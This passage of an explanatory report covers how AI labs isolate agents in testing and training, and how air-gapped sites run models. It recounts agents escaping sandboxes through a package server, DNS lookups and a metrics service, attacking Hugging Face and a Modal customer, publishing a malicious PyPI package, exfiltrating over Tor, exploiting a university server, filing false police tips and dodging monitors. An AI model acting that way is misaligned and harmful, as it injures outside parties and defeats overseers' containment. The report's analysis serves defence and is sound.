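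| Anthropic | Misconfigured boundary | Would have prevented it, if somebody had checked it | Same as for an air gap | No help on its own | Too late, because nobody noticed for months |
| Meta | Misconfigured boundary | Same as for Anthropic | Same as for Anthropic | No help on its own | Unclear |
| AISI | Agents misused permitted access | Would have prevented it, but changed the test | Same as for an air gap | Would have removed one reason for internet access | Stopped it after three days |

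Loading packages in advance looks like the best trade-off for OpenAI. Staff could have copied a large selection of packages onto the server and then disconnected it from the internet. Agents could still have installed software, though some tasks would have failed because an unusual package was missing. Agents could also still have used the server as a message board, so OpenAI would have needed to make it read-only or give each sandbox its own copy.

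An air gap around the whole research network would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI. The agents that took over the research cluster on 19 July began with a publicly known flaw and an attack for it that they had retrieved from the internet. Without internet access, they would have had to write their own attack, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did in the Trail of Bits test. Protecting the cluster would have required a boundary between it and the sandboxes.

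Outside testers such as AISI and Irregular can't use a strict air gap or a one-way link unless the developer hands over the model itself. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, and the sandbox has to exchange messages with it throughout the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a more practical default for cyber tests, in which the sandbox can connect only to the model's own service and the login keys stay outside the sandbox. One permitted address is much easier to guard than the whole internet, but it still needs guarding, because the Claude Cowork leak used a permitted connection to Anthropic's servers.

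Separation is hardest to justify for AISI's cyber tests. The testers could have supplied the tools in advance, but an attacker without internet access is less realistic. AISI has chosen to add detailed network controls and live monitoring, and to require a justification each time it grants internet access. These measures keep some of the realism but, unlike an air gap, they work only if the rules and monitoring detect misuse.

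### A disconnect has to come in time

Pulling a cable only helps once someone knows there is a reason to do it. At OpenAI, the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, but the alert came 11 days later, on 19 July, when the intrusion at Hugging Face was already over. The agents had first gained internet access in May, almost eight weeks before the alert.

According to the technical report's timeline, the agents took about 32 hours after getting back online to run code in an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They took a little over three days to extract the first secrets from a Hugging Face server. Disconnecting the agents on the second evening would therefore have been too late to protect Modal's customer but in time to prevent the extraction from Hugging Face.

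OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the test after the alert of 27 June, or by keeping the rebuilt server offline after 5 July. It did not decide to stop, and having a physical switch would not have changed that. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also begun monitoring models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

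AISI acted much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test.

Disconnecting an agent also doesn't remove what it has already released. Mythos 5's malicious package would have stayed on PyPI after someone unplugged the agent, and each computer that installed it would still have run it. PyPI's own security system removed the package, but only after 15 systems had run it.

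### Isolation and the models' behaviour

SANS ISC's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a diary for security professionals, responded to the Hugging Face attack with old advice to isolate whatever runs code and limit what stolen credentials can do. A virtual machine also isolates code, so this advice does not necessarily require a physical gap, but the OpenAI case supports having one for tests of this kind. Agents took over the virtual machine and found new flaws in the package server, but neither would have got them to Hugging Face if the server had had no route to the internet.

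Anthropic accepts that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but argues that containment does not address why a model acted as it did, and that Claude should behave well even when other safeguards fail. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude had said it thought it was in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement after a longer investigation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

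Those newer models are better, but 30% is still far too high for good behaviour to replace isolation. Even a very large improvement might not be enough, because laboratories run these tests so often. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Suppose a model attacks an outsider in one run out of 100, and a similar improvement reduces this to one in 10,000. There would still be about 14 attacks over the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review. AISI likewise concludes that tests should not depend for containment on a model choosing to leave the boundary alone.

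Isolation is no substitute for better behaviour, because most agents will eventually do work that requires a network connection. Poor isolation during training can also teach a model to look for ways around its restrictions. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and using tools they were not meant to have, and that such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the model.

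If a laboratory disconnects its agents but keeps giving them tasks that need the internet, it will create more impossible tasks, which can lead agents to look for a way out. The agent that first probed Artifactory in May did so because its task depended on files it couldn't reach. Of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. To avoid creating more such tasks, the laboratory has to put the necessary material inside the boundary before the work begins.

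## Training frontier models without the internet

Gathering everything an agent needs in advance is manageable for a set of hacking exercises but much harder for training in general, because agents learn to search, shop and write programs by practising on websites and software that other people run. In 2026 OpenAI took its frontier (most capable) models off the live internet during training. It gave them a stored copy of the web instead, which it calls the offline world, but in September a model found a way out of it.

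### Why agents train online

A language model first learns from a very large collection of stored text, which requires no live internet connection. A connection becomes useful later, during reinforcement learning, when the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*, OpenAI researchers describe giving the model a set of tools and letting it discover by trial and error when to use each one. Since the grader only has to judge the result, nobody has to demonstrate every click, and OpenAI can train agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once.

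The researchers design tasks to match the jobs they want the finished product to do. A product that answers questions about recent events needs practice with a search engine. Programming tasks need software packages, travel tasks need a booking site, and the spreadsheet task that started the trouble at OpenAI in May needed files on Google Drive. The easiest way to supply these is to let the agent use the real services, because somebody else already keeps them running.

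The number of people involved makes restrictions harder to impose. An OpenAI security engineer, who posts anonymously on X but whose job the company has confirmed, wrote in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments. A new network rule can break a task whose designer didn't know about the rule.

### Two pauses

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The company also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold at publication. Another reason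 for these measures was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability it classes as critical.

Under the network standard set out in the August post, no single compromised program or supporting service should be enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

The offline world must already have been in use by 20 September, because OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026), describes a model getting outside it that day. Some news reports instead describe the offline world as a response to later events. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, for example, gives the tests that followed the September escape as the reason for the change.

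The model was training on a search task that required it to identify a person from biographical details and clues in a blog post. Its search tool covered only stored pages and returned nothing relevant. The model then wrote code to query other search engines directly, but those requests failed, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions, pauses training* (2026). Next it tried the domain name system (DNS). The server that looked up website addresses was still forwarding some requests to the outside world. Each lookup sends a short message and gets a short reply, so the model could exchange short messages with the outside world, and it used them to question a public chatbot.

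虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that the model asked for the capital of France, got the answer "Paris", and then sent the clues about the person, but never found out who the person was.

The model gained almost nothing, but OpenAI's safeguards had failed in a worrying way. The company's safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough to go ahead, had by its own account "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". One misconfigured service made that assumption false, although the August standard was supposed to make a single failure harmless.

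The monitoring worked better at first. It flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run then continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop staff expected never happened. OpenAI's August rule for its most severe alerts had allowed 30 minutes.

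OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the reward system had correctly penalised what it did. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI had made after July had proved insufficient. To fix the DNS fault, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names and record types, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Either block alone would have prevented the access.

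In November OpenAI also described a remedy for the slow shutdown, a system called Control Room that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to provide their own off switch. But most of the delay on 20 September seems to have come before anyone gave the order to stop.

### Testing the boundary with agents

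OpenAI used the second pause to attack its own defences. It had teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, try to break out of isolated copies of its infrastructure, and gave them source code and configuration details. Some agents had to reach an outside server. Others had to cross internal boundaries or exchange messages, and from these attempts the company learned that agents could signal through a shared processor.

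In one set of tests, the researchers gave the agents complete control of the physical server, as if the agents had already escaped the sandbox and evaded the monitoring. Only the outer network controls remained. 虎嗅网 reports that one agent connected to the service that collects performance figures, which the firewall allowed. The agent then reached a part of the service that was supposed to be off limits and used it to contact outside addresses.

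The July agents had done much the same with a package server, and the September model with a DNS server. In each case the agent had no direct internet access but could reach a machine that did. OpenAI had kept a few such services for metrics, logging and authentication (checking who is allowed to use what), and its agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

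OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. This is somewhat reassuring, but it means containment depends partly on the monitors, which have had flaws. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (2026) notes.

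Some outsiders thought the tests proved little. 虎嗅网 quotes a commenter who complained that OpenAI had given the agents all the tools and was now pretending to be surprised. Because the agents had help, the results can't show how likely an unaided escape is. Giving them help was still a sensible way to look for holes, because a later model may be able to find one without it.

The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that a lot of web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone recognised it as a security problem, but had not released a new version. Blocking internet access does not protect a laboratory from flaws in the ordinary software it uses.

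Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, and OpenAI announced the changes on 23 October. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, one reason to hold research to a stricter standard than products is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. OpenAI now includes large-scale attacks by agents in the safety cases for frontier training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September recommend attacking every service a model could access, including the stored web.

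### Anthropic's restrictions

In April, Anthropic started a security drive that included setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, though a default can have exceptions. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also paused the riskier RL environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to catch escape attempts. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them.

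On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations. It had found Claude models misusing real websites, including some run by US government agencies, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In one case, after a university's online analysis tool returned an error, the model found a flaw in the tool and ran commands on the university's server. In another, a model submitted invented information through a police tip form, and the recipients' system flagged the submission as spam.

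Anthropic judged the real-world harm minimal, but the cases matter for deciding what to isolate because they came from a review Anthropic had widened beyond hacking tests. An agent doing ordinary web research can also break into a system if that looks like the way to finish the task.

Anthropic's October restriction covers evaluations, whereas OpenAI's policy covers frontier training and most evaluations. Anthropic moved some public tests offline and stopped using others. It plans to keep the restriction until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI will wait for improvements that "justify broader internet access", which is a vaguer condition. Engadget points out that the company hasn't explained what those improvements would be.

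### What a stored web can replace

OpenAI built the offline world by saving a vast number of web pages and indexing them. An agent searches this index and opens the saved copies, with no connection to the original sites.

For research tasks, a stored web can even be better than the live one. If 1,000 copies of a model attempt the same question over a week, they all see the same pages, so the grader can compare them fairly. On the live web, somebody might correct a page partway through the week and make the expected answer wrong.

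An agent can read the price of a flight on a saved airline page, but it can't book the flight because no server is there to take the booking. For such tasks, a laboratory has to build a working imitation of the site. WebArena, an independent research project, built imitations of a shopping site, a forum, a content management system and a code-sharing site, all of which researchers can run on their own machines. If the task is to create a code repository, the grader checks that the repository now exists on the imitation site. OpenAI also wants its models to learn to use applications offline, not just to read.

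An imitation of the web starts going out of date as soon as it is finished. It won't contain later news, and a shop it copies may redesign its checkout or start blocking automated visitors. An agent that has practised only on the old checkout may then get stuck on the new one.

Imitation websites also lack real consequences. A wrong order in an imitation shop harms no one, and the site resets before the next attempt. This is intentional, but it could teach a model that mistakes on websites don't matter. The model also may not recognise the real web when it is given access, since Claude models had trouble doing so in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

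The defects that matter most for containment are gaps in the information the agent can find, because they create more of the impossible tasks that encourage escapes. If the stored web had no answer for one task in 200, an agent could not honestly complete 500 tasks in a set of 100,000. Anthropic asks its outside testers to confirm in advance that every exercise can be solved. A laboratory could do the same for tasks on a stored web, and could also reward an agent for reporting that it can't find the answer.

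No one seems to have published a measurement of how much ability models lose by training this way. OpenAI says the live internet isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", but that is an assurance from the company that made the decision. The cleanest test would train one copy of a model on the live web and another on the stored web, then compare them on live tasks, but training the first copy would involve the risk that OpenAI wants to avoid. A safer test would give a model trained offline the same tasks on imitation sites and, under close supervision, on the real ones. Much worse results on the real sites would suggest that the imitations had left out something important.

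### Offline models on connected machines

Exame reports that OpenAI's infrastructure is not physically disconnected from the internet. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it needs some outside connections to run and monitor experiments. In November OpenAI wrote that "network and cloud perimeters" cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Those perimeters consist of firewalls and access rules, so the cluster is logically isolated rather than air-gapped. In effect, OpenAI runs each agent in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, on a computer with a filtered outside connection.

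OpenAI could probably narrow some of the remaining connections. Performance figures and logs only need to travel outward, so a data diode could carry them. An agent that took over the sending machine could still leak information, and might attack the receiving machine with a malicious log entry. But it would get no replies, so it could not consult a chatbot or adjust an attack on another company's server after seeing what went wrong. Authentication needs traffic in both directions, so OpenAI would have to run it inside the boundary.

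The offline policy also applies only to research. Once a model passes its safety review and OpenAI's employees start using it for practical work, they can let it reach more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal systems. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on live monitoring.

### Protecting the weights is a different job

RAND, a US research institute, has proposed physically isolating AI models to prevent people from stealing them. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security, against thieves ranging from amateurs to the most capable governments. The highest, Level 5, calls for physically isolating the systems that hold the weights. An outside group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working on how laboratories could reach it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the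 software company Coder, points out that RAND's levels don't measure whether a sandbox will hold an agent.

Stealing a model's weights requires moving far more data than an escape does. If a laboratory limited outgoing traffic to one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to extract a one-terabyte file of weights. But an agent could still send a million 1,000-byte messages a day, far more than the model that escaped in September needed.

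| Measure | Against theft of the weights | Against an agent getting out |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on outgoing data | Strong | Weak, because useful messages are short |
| Fewer staff accounts with access to the weights | Strong against insiders and stolen passwords | Little help |
| Stored web in place of the live one | Little help | Strong if no other route is open |
| Air gap around the whole cluster | Strong, except against people on site | Strong, except for whatever people carry out |

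The TechRadar article recommends comparing sandboxes with a scheme, published in March 2026, that scores seven layers of defence separately. A layer scores 1 out of 4 for strength if the agent can ignore the restriction, 2 if software enforces it in a way that the agent can't bypass but an operator could change, and 4 if the limit is structural. OpenAI's network controls would probably score a 2, since a wrong setting was enough to open a route in September, while a missing cable would presumably score a 4.

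### What isolation costs a laboratory

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It gave no sum, but estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. Not all of this overhead comes from isolation, because even a laboratory with no internet connection would want to monitor its agents. The delays are hard to total because the two-week pause and the 11-day pause covered different work, and many projects stayed on hold until OpenAI had moved them to the new environments.

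As part of its security drive, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. If each engineer spent two months on the effort, the total would be 25 person-years, though only part of that was spent on isolation.

Neither company has reported disconnecting its training data centres from the internet, which would probably cost much more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere in the world. He also questioned whether the security benefits would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

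Cybersecurity experts interviewed by Alspach for the trade publication CRN were more favourable. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, they said air-gapped environments may be essential for testing the models with the strongest hacking skills, because OpenAI's agents had already got past standard network restrictions. The experts were discussing tests and Adler entire data centres, so both could be right. A laboratory could disconnect one small cluster from the internet for hacking tests, send a team to work beside it for a few weeks, and leave its other data centres connected.

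Even for training, Adler's argument applies only to a strict air gap. Researchers in San Francisco could use a training cluster in Iowa over an encrypted link, as governments do with classified networks, from terminals that connect to nothing else. No server on the network would need a route to the internet, and the researchers would not have to move to Iowa. But thousands of them would need a second computer, as Singapore's civil servants did, and somebody would have to inspect and bring in every software package and dataset they wanted. This would be a serious burden in a field where people change their experiments every day. The anonymous OpenAI engineer, who gets five to ten comments under almost every post telling the company to just unplug its models, thinks sandboxing is harder than it sounds but tractable.

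Better engineering does less to solve the problem Adler raised about acting alone. A laboratory that accepts slower research may lose ground to competitors that don't. Anthropic wrote in August that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted their models' access to the live internet, but each had set its own rules and could relax them when it chose.

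## AI systems inside isolated networks

A finished model doesn't need the internet to run. Its weights are a file, and any computer with enough suitable chips can load them and produce answers. Governments already run models this way. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated Top Secret cloud for the US Defense Department to test, according to FedScoop. Two years later the department, which now calls itself the War Department, agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, to bring their AI onto its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names two environments, Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

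### Getting a model in

The simplest model to install is an open-weight one, which anyone can download. In June 2026 the software company Palantir introduced a system for US agencies built on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* that an agency can train a model further on its own data, inside its isolated network, and keep the resulting weights.

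The large cloud providers sell more of the work ready-made. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, an installation goes roughly like this:

1. Google surveys the site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, and designs the system.
2. A hardware supplier delivers the computers already mounted in racks.
3. Somebody downloads the software and its documentation on a connected machine and copies them to a portable drive.
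4. Staff carry the drive inside and compute a checksum, a short value that changes if the file has changed. If it matches the expected value, they install the software.

The comparison protects against tampering only if the expected value arrives separately from the software. If both are on the same drive, anyone who altered the software could have altered the value too.

Checking where a model came from is much easier than checking what it will do. Nobody can read billions of weights and find a hidden tendency to sabotage certain tasks. The files around a model can also carry conventional malicious code. The July intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran commands when the company's software processed it, and an isolated site that imports datasets could be attacked the same way. Such a site can reduce the risk by accepting only formats that cannot contain programs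 and by testing each new model on a spare machine before connecting it to anything.

A developer that supplies a closed model to a customer with an isolated network must let the weights be stored at a site it doesn't control. One way to protect them is to ship them encrypted. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* describes a system that releases the decryption key only if the customer's processors and software pass a check. The key service can run inside the isolated site, so the check needs no outside connection.

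### Computing power and documents

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. They fit on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which has a little over two terabytes of chip memory. At a full byte per parameter, the model would need two servers. Carrying the compressed model into an isolated network is comparatively easy, since a drive that copies one gigabyte a second can transfer it in about 23 minutes.

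The harder problem is fixed capacity. An isolated office has only the chips it bought, while a connected one can rent more for a busy week. Agents make shortages more likely because a single job can involve hundreds of calls to the model. Sambi (2026) says in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that Google's software for isolated sites can set quotas and put urgent requests first.

The model also needs a searchable store of documents. Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* includes embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If a mechanic asks why a pump seal keeps leaking, the system can convert the question in the same way, find the stored passages with the most similar numbers, and give them to the main model. This works well as long as the right manual is on the network. If the manufacturer withdrew that seal last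 month and nobody has brought the notice into the network, the system may recommend ordering another one.

### Updates and logs

Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* explains how to update a small air-gapped system. The instructions follow the usual routine for removable media, with a signature check on each side of the gap. A single command then tests the equipment and updates everything from the operating systems to the network switch, waiting for each step to finish.

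Someone still has to decide to install a new model on an isolated network. For customers who operate the system themselves, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* commits the company to making new versions available. New weights also need more testing than an ordinary patch, because an agent that followed its instructions reliably with the old model may misread them with the new one. A busy site therefore has a good reason to delay the change.

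Delays in patching ordinary software are becoming more dangerous. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. An isolated site that installs patches months late gives attackers much more time to do this. They still have to get the attack into the network, but an AI agent already inside could study the patches waiting on the site's own update server.

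A supplier may want logs sent out of the isolated network to diagnose a fault, and a central security team may want them to look for misuse, but an agent's log can contain the secret documents it was reading. Spectro Cloud's product keeps a full record inside the customer's environment and can export it to common monitoring programs. Free text in the logs is riskier to release because the agent wrote some of it, so a cautious site would send out only error codes and counts in a fixed format, over a one-way link, and let investigators read the rest on site.

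### A weaker model or fewer tools

An isolated agent can perform worse than a connected one because its model is weaker or because it has fewer tools. These two causes need different remedies, though people often confuse them.

Suppose an agent has to review a contract with a parts supplier. If it misunderstands a clause about late delivery, a better model might get it right, and the site can import one. If it can't find out whether the supplier has gone bankrupt since signing, no model could, and the site needs to import the company register. As a rough test, if an expert locked in a room with the same files would also be stuck, the agent lacks information or access rather than intelligence.

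Isolation always takes away some tools, but it doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model, because some closed models are available on isolated networks. *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (Phillips, 2026) says that Microsoft made GPT-5.2 available in its Secret and Top Secret clouds on 15 January 2026. The model was released publicly on 11 December 2025, according to Epoch AI, so users of these clouds waited 35 days. That may be unusually quick, since Microsoft (2026) says it accelerated the timeline partly because of demand from government customers.

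### How far behind are the open models?

A site that cannot get a closed model can use an open one, but the best open models are about three to six months behind in general capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, which matters to agencies that won't run a Chinese model. On Epoch AI's own index, the average gap was four months in the first part of 2026.

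The gap is wider for some skills. In September Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it found GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. UK AISI estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested before.

Public tests probably overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months when the questions are public and by eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. An isolated site's own work is more like a private test, so the larger figure may be the better estimate of the lag there.

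The gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the strongest open ones. American export rules are limiting Chinese developers' access to chips, and American laboratories are making it harder for others to train on their models' output.

These figures describe a newly chosen model, but an isolated site may keep a model for a long time, and by this measure it falls another day behind every day. If a site picks an open model that is three months behind, spends two months approving it and uses it for a year, the model is five months behind when it enters use and 17 months behind at the end. A closed model that arrives after 35 days and stays for a year ends up about 13 months behind. In this example, keeping either model for the full year adds 12 months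 to the lag, while choosing the open model over the closed one adds about four.

Something like this seems to have happened in Microsoft's classified clouds. In August 2026, Sanfilippo's *Azure Government* (2024), a regularly updated guide, still listed GPT-5.2 as a recent addition to them, though the model was eight months old. Government customers on a connected service could already use the newer GPT-5.6 family, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). GPT-5.2, a closed model, had reached the classified clouds quickly, but within about five months, in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anybody could download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), judged its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's.

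These comparisons are between different models, so none of them measures how much worse an agent performs without its tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records which of its tests involve tools, but not how the same model would do without them. A site could measure the difference by giving one model 100 typical jobs twice, once with web search and once with only the stored files. Until somebody publishes such a test on realistic work, the best guide is what each kind of task requires.

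### Which tasks survive

| Task | What it needs from outside | What happens in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing local files | Nothing once the files are loaded | Survives |
| Coding with stored packages | Packages and documentation, brought in from time to time | Mostly survives |
| Working with live services | A constant two-way connection | Fails unless the service is inside the boundary |
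| Buying or communicating | Another person or company | Only the preparation survives |

An agent that searches 40,000 maintenance reports for recurring faults loses almost nothing by being isolated. Isolation affects coding slightly more. If a program needs a package that nobody stored, the agent can ask a person to bring it in or write a substitute, which takes longer and may have new bugs. Asking should be easy, because an agent with an impossible task may look for a way out, as OpenAI's did. Sambi lists development, coding and data analysis as things agents can do inside Google's isolated systems, and all three belong in the first two rows.

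An AI system on an isolated network can use live services inside the network but not those outside it. A hospital's agent can consult the hospital's own patient records without an internet connection, but it can't check another hospital's free beds. A periodic copy of outside data can sometimes replace a live connection. A weather forecast carried in each morning is good enough for planning next week's roof repairs, but a helicopter crew needs a fresher one.

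Isolation hampers buying and communicating the most. An isolated agent can compare stored price lists and draft an order, which a clerk can then place from a connected computer. This manual step is impractical for answering 1,000 customers but tolerable for ten orders a day. It may even improve the ordering process, since a person has to look at each order before any money moves.

### When a local model is the better one

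When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, a model on its own servers did work that stronger hosted models would not. The security team first sent its attack logs to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one.

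Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, running on its own servers. The model helped the team rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this work took hours instead of days. The logs contained stolen credentials, none of which left the company's systems during the analysis.

The servers were not isolated, so the advantage came from local control rather than an air gap. An air-gapped site would have had the same advantage if it had installed the model beforehand. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model tested and ready, and SANS likewise says the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process. Smaller firms may be able to afford the equipment. One reader commented under Hugging Face's account that four of NVIDIA's small desktop AI computers can run GLM-5.2 for this kind of work,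 though nobody there confirmed it.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks, and it notes that anyone running an open-weight model can get around its safeguards anyway. A hosted provider can monitor for misuse and close accounts, but on an isolated network the supplier usually can't see how the model is used, so the site has to monitor use itself.

### Harm inside the boundary

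An air gap around a refinery stops an agent inside it from attacking other companies, but doesn't protect the refinery from the agent. An agent that can adjust a valve can set it wrongly without an internet connection. On a military network, an agent could corrupt the supply records or send a unit's spare parts to the wrong base. It could also show a secret document to a colleague who has no permission to read it, because people on the same isolated network usually have different permissions.

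Some open models can also do deliberate damage. In July 2026, the British and American AI institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could work its way through a simulated company network and steal data. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it as significantly less capable than the newest frontier models.

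The condition about initial access is less reassuring on an isolated network, because an agent that staff have installed there already has a login, while an outside attacker would struggle to get in. The network may also be weakly defended, in the sense the institutes meant, if its owners have trusted the air gap and patched slowly. The agent would still need a reason to attack, but a malicious instruction hidden in an imported document could give it one.

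### Agents that operate devices

In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured some of these dangers in a working home-automation system. Three agents, running on a small desktop computer, a phone and a mini PC, controlled lights, switches and other devices. They exchanged commands through MQTT, a simple messaging system that many connected devices use.

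An agent's command took an average of 117 milliseconds to reach a device and for confirmation of the change to come back. No person can intervene that quickly. An automatic monitor might be able to, because a door lock takes about half a second to move, but Zhan and colleagues did not build such a monitor.

They also sent forged commands, and the messaging system accepted every kind they tried, including commands with a false sender, commands with no sender, and old commands sent again. An air gap doesn't prevent this, because the forger can be another agent on the same network. Giving each agent its own signing key, and having the messaging system check the signatures, would stop one agent from impersonating another.

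The forgeries also led the coordinating agent to treat the channel as untrustworthy and refuse genuine commands from its operator, who had to confirm them through the messaging app Telegram. An isolated plant can't use Telegram, so it needs a second way to reach its agents, and preferably a switch that cuts power to the equipment without relying on them.

In a ten-minute session with 280 device operations, no device traffic left the local network. The network was not truly air-gapped, because the agents relied largely on cloud companies' models, and the traffic measurement excluded what they sent to those models. In another test, the researchers gave the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could handle. The software switched to a cloud model without notifying anyone, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers discovered the switch by monitoring which internet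 addresses the phone looked up.

An air gap would have helped in this case because the request could not have left the network. The agent would have failed visibly instead of sending household data to another company unnoticed. But when an agent controls a pump or a furnace, a failure partway through a job can itself be dangerous, so the equipment needs a safe state that it can reach without the agent.

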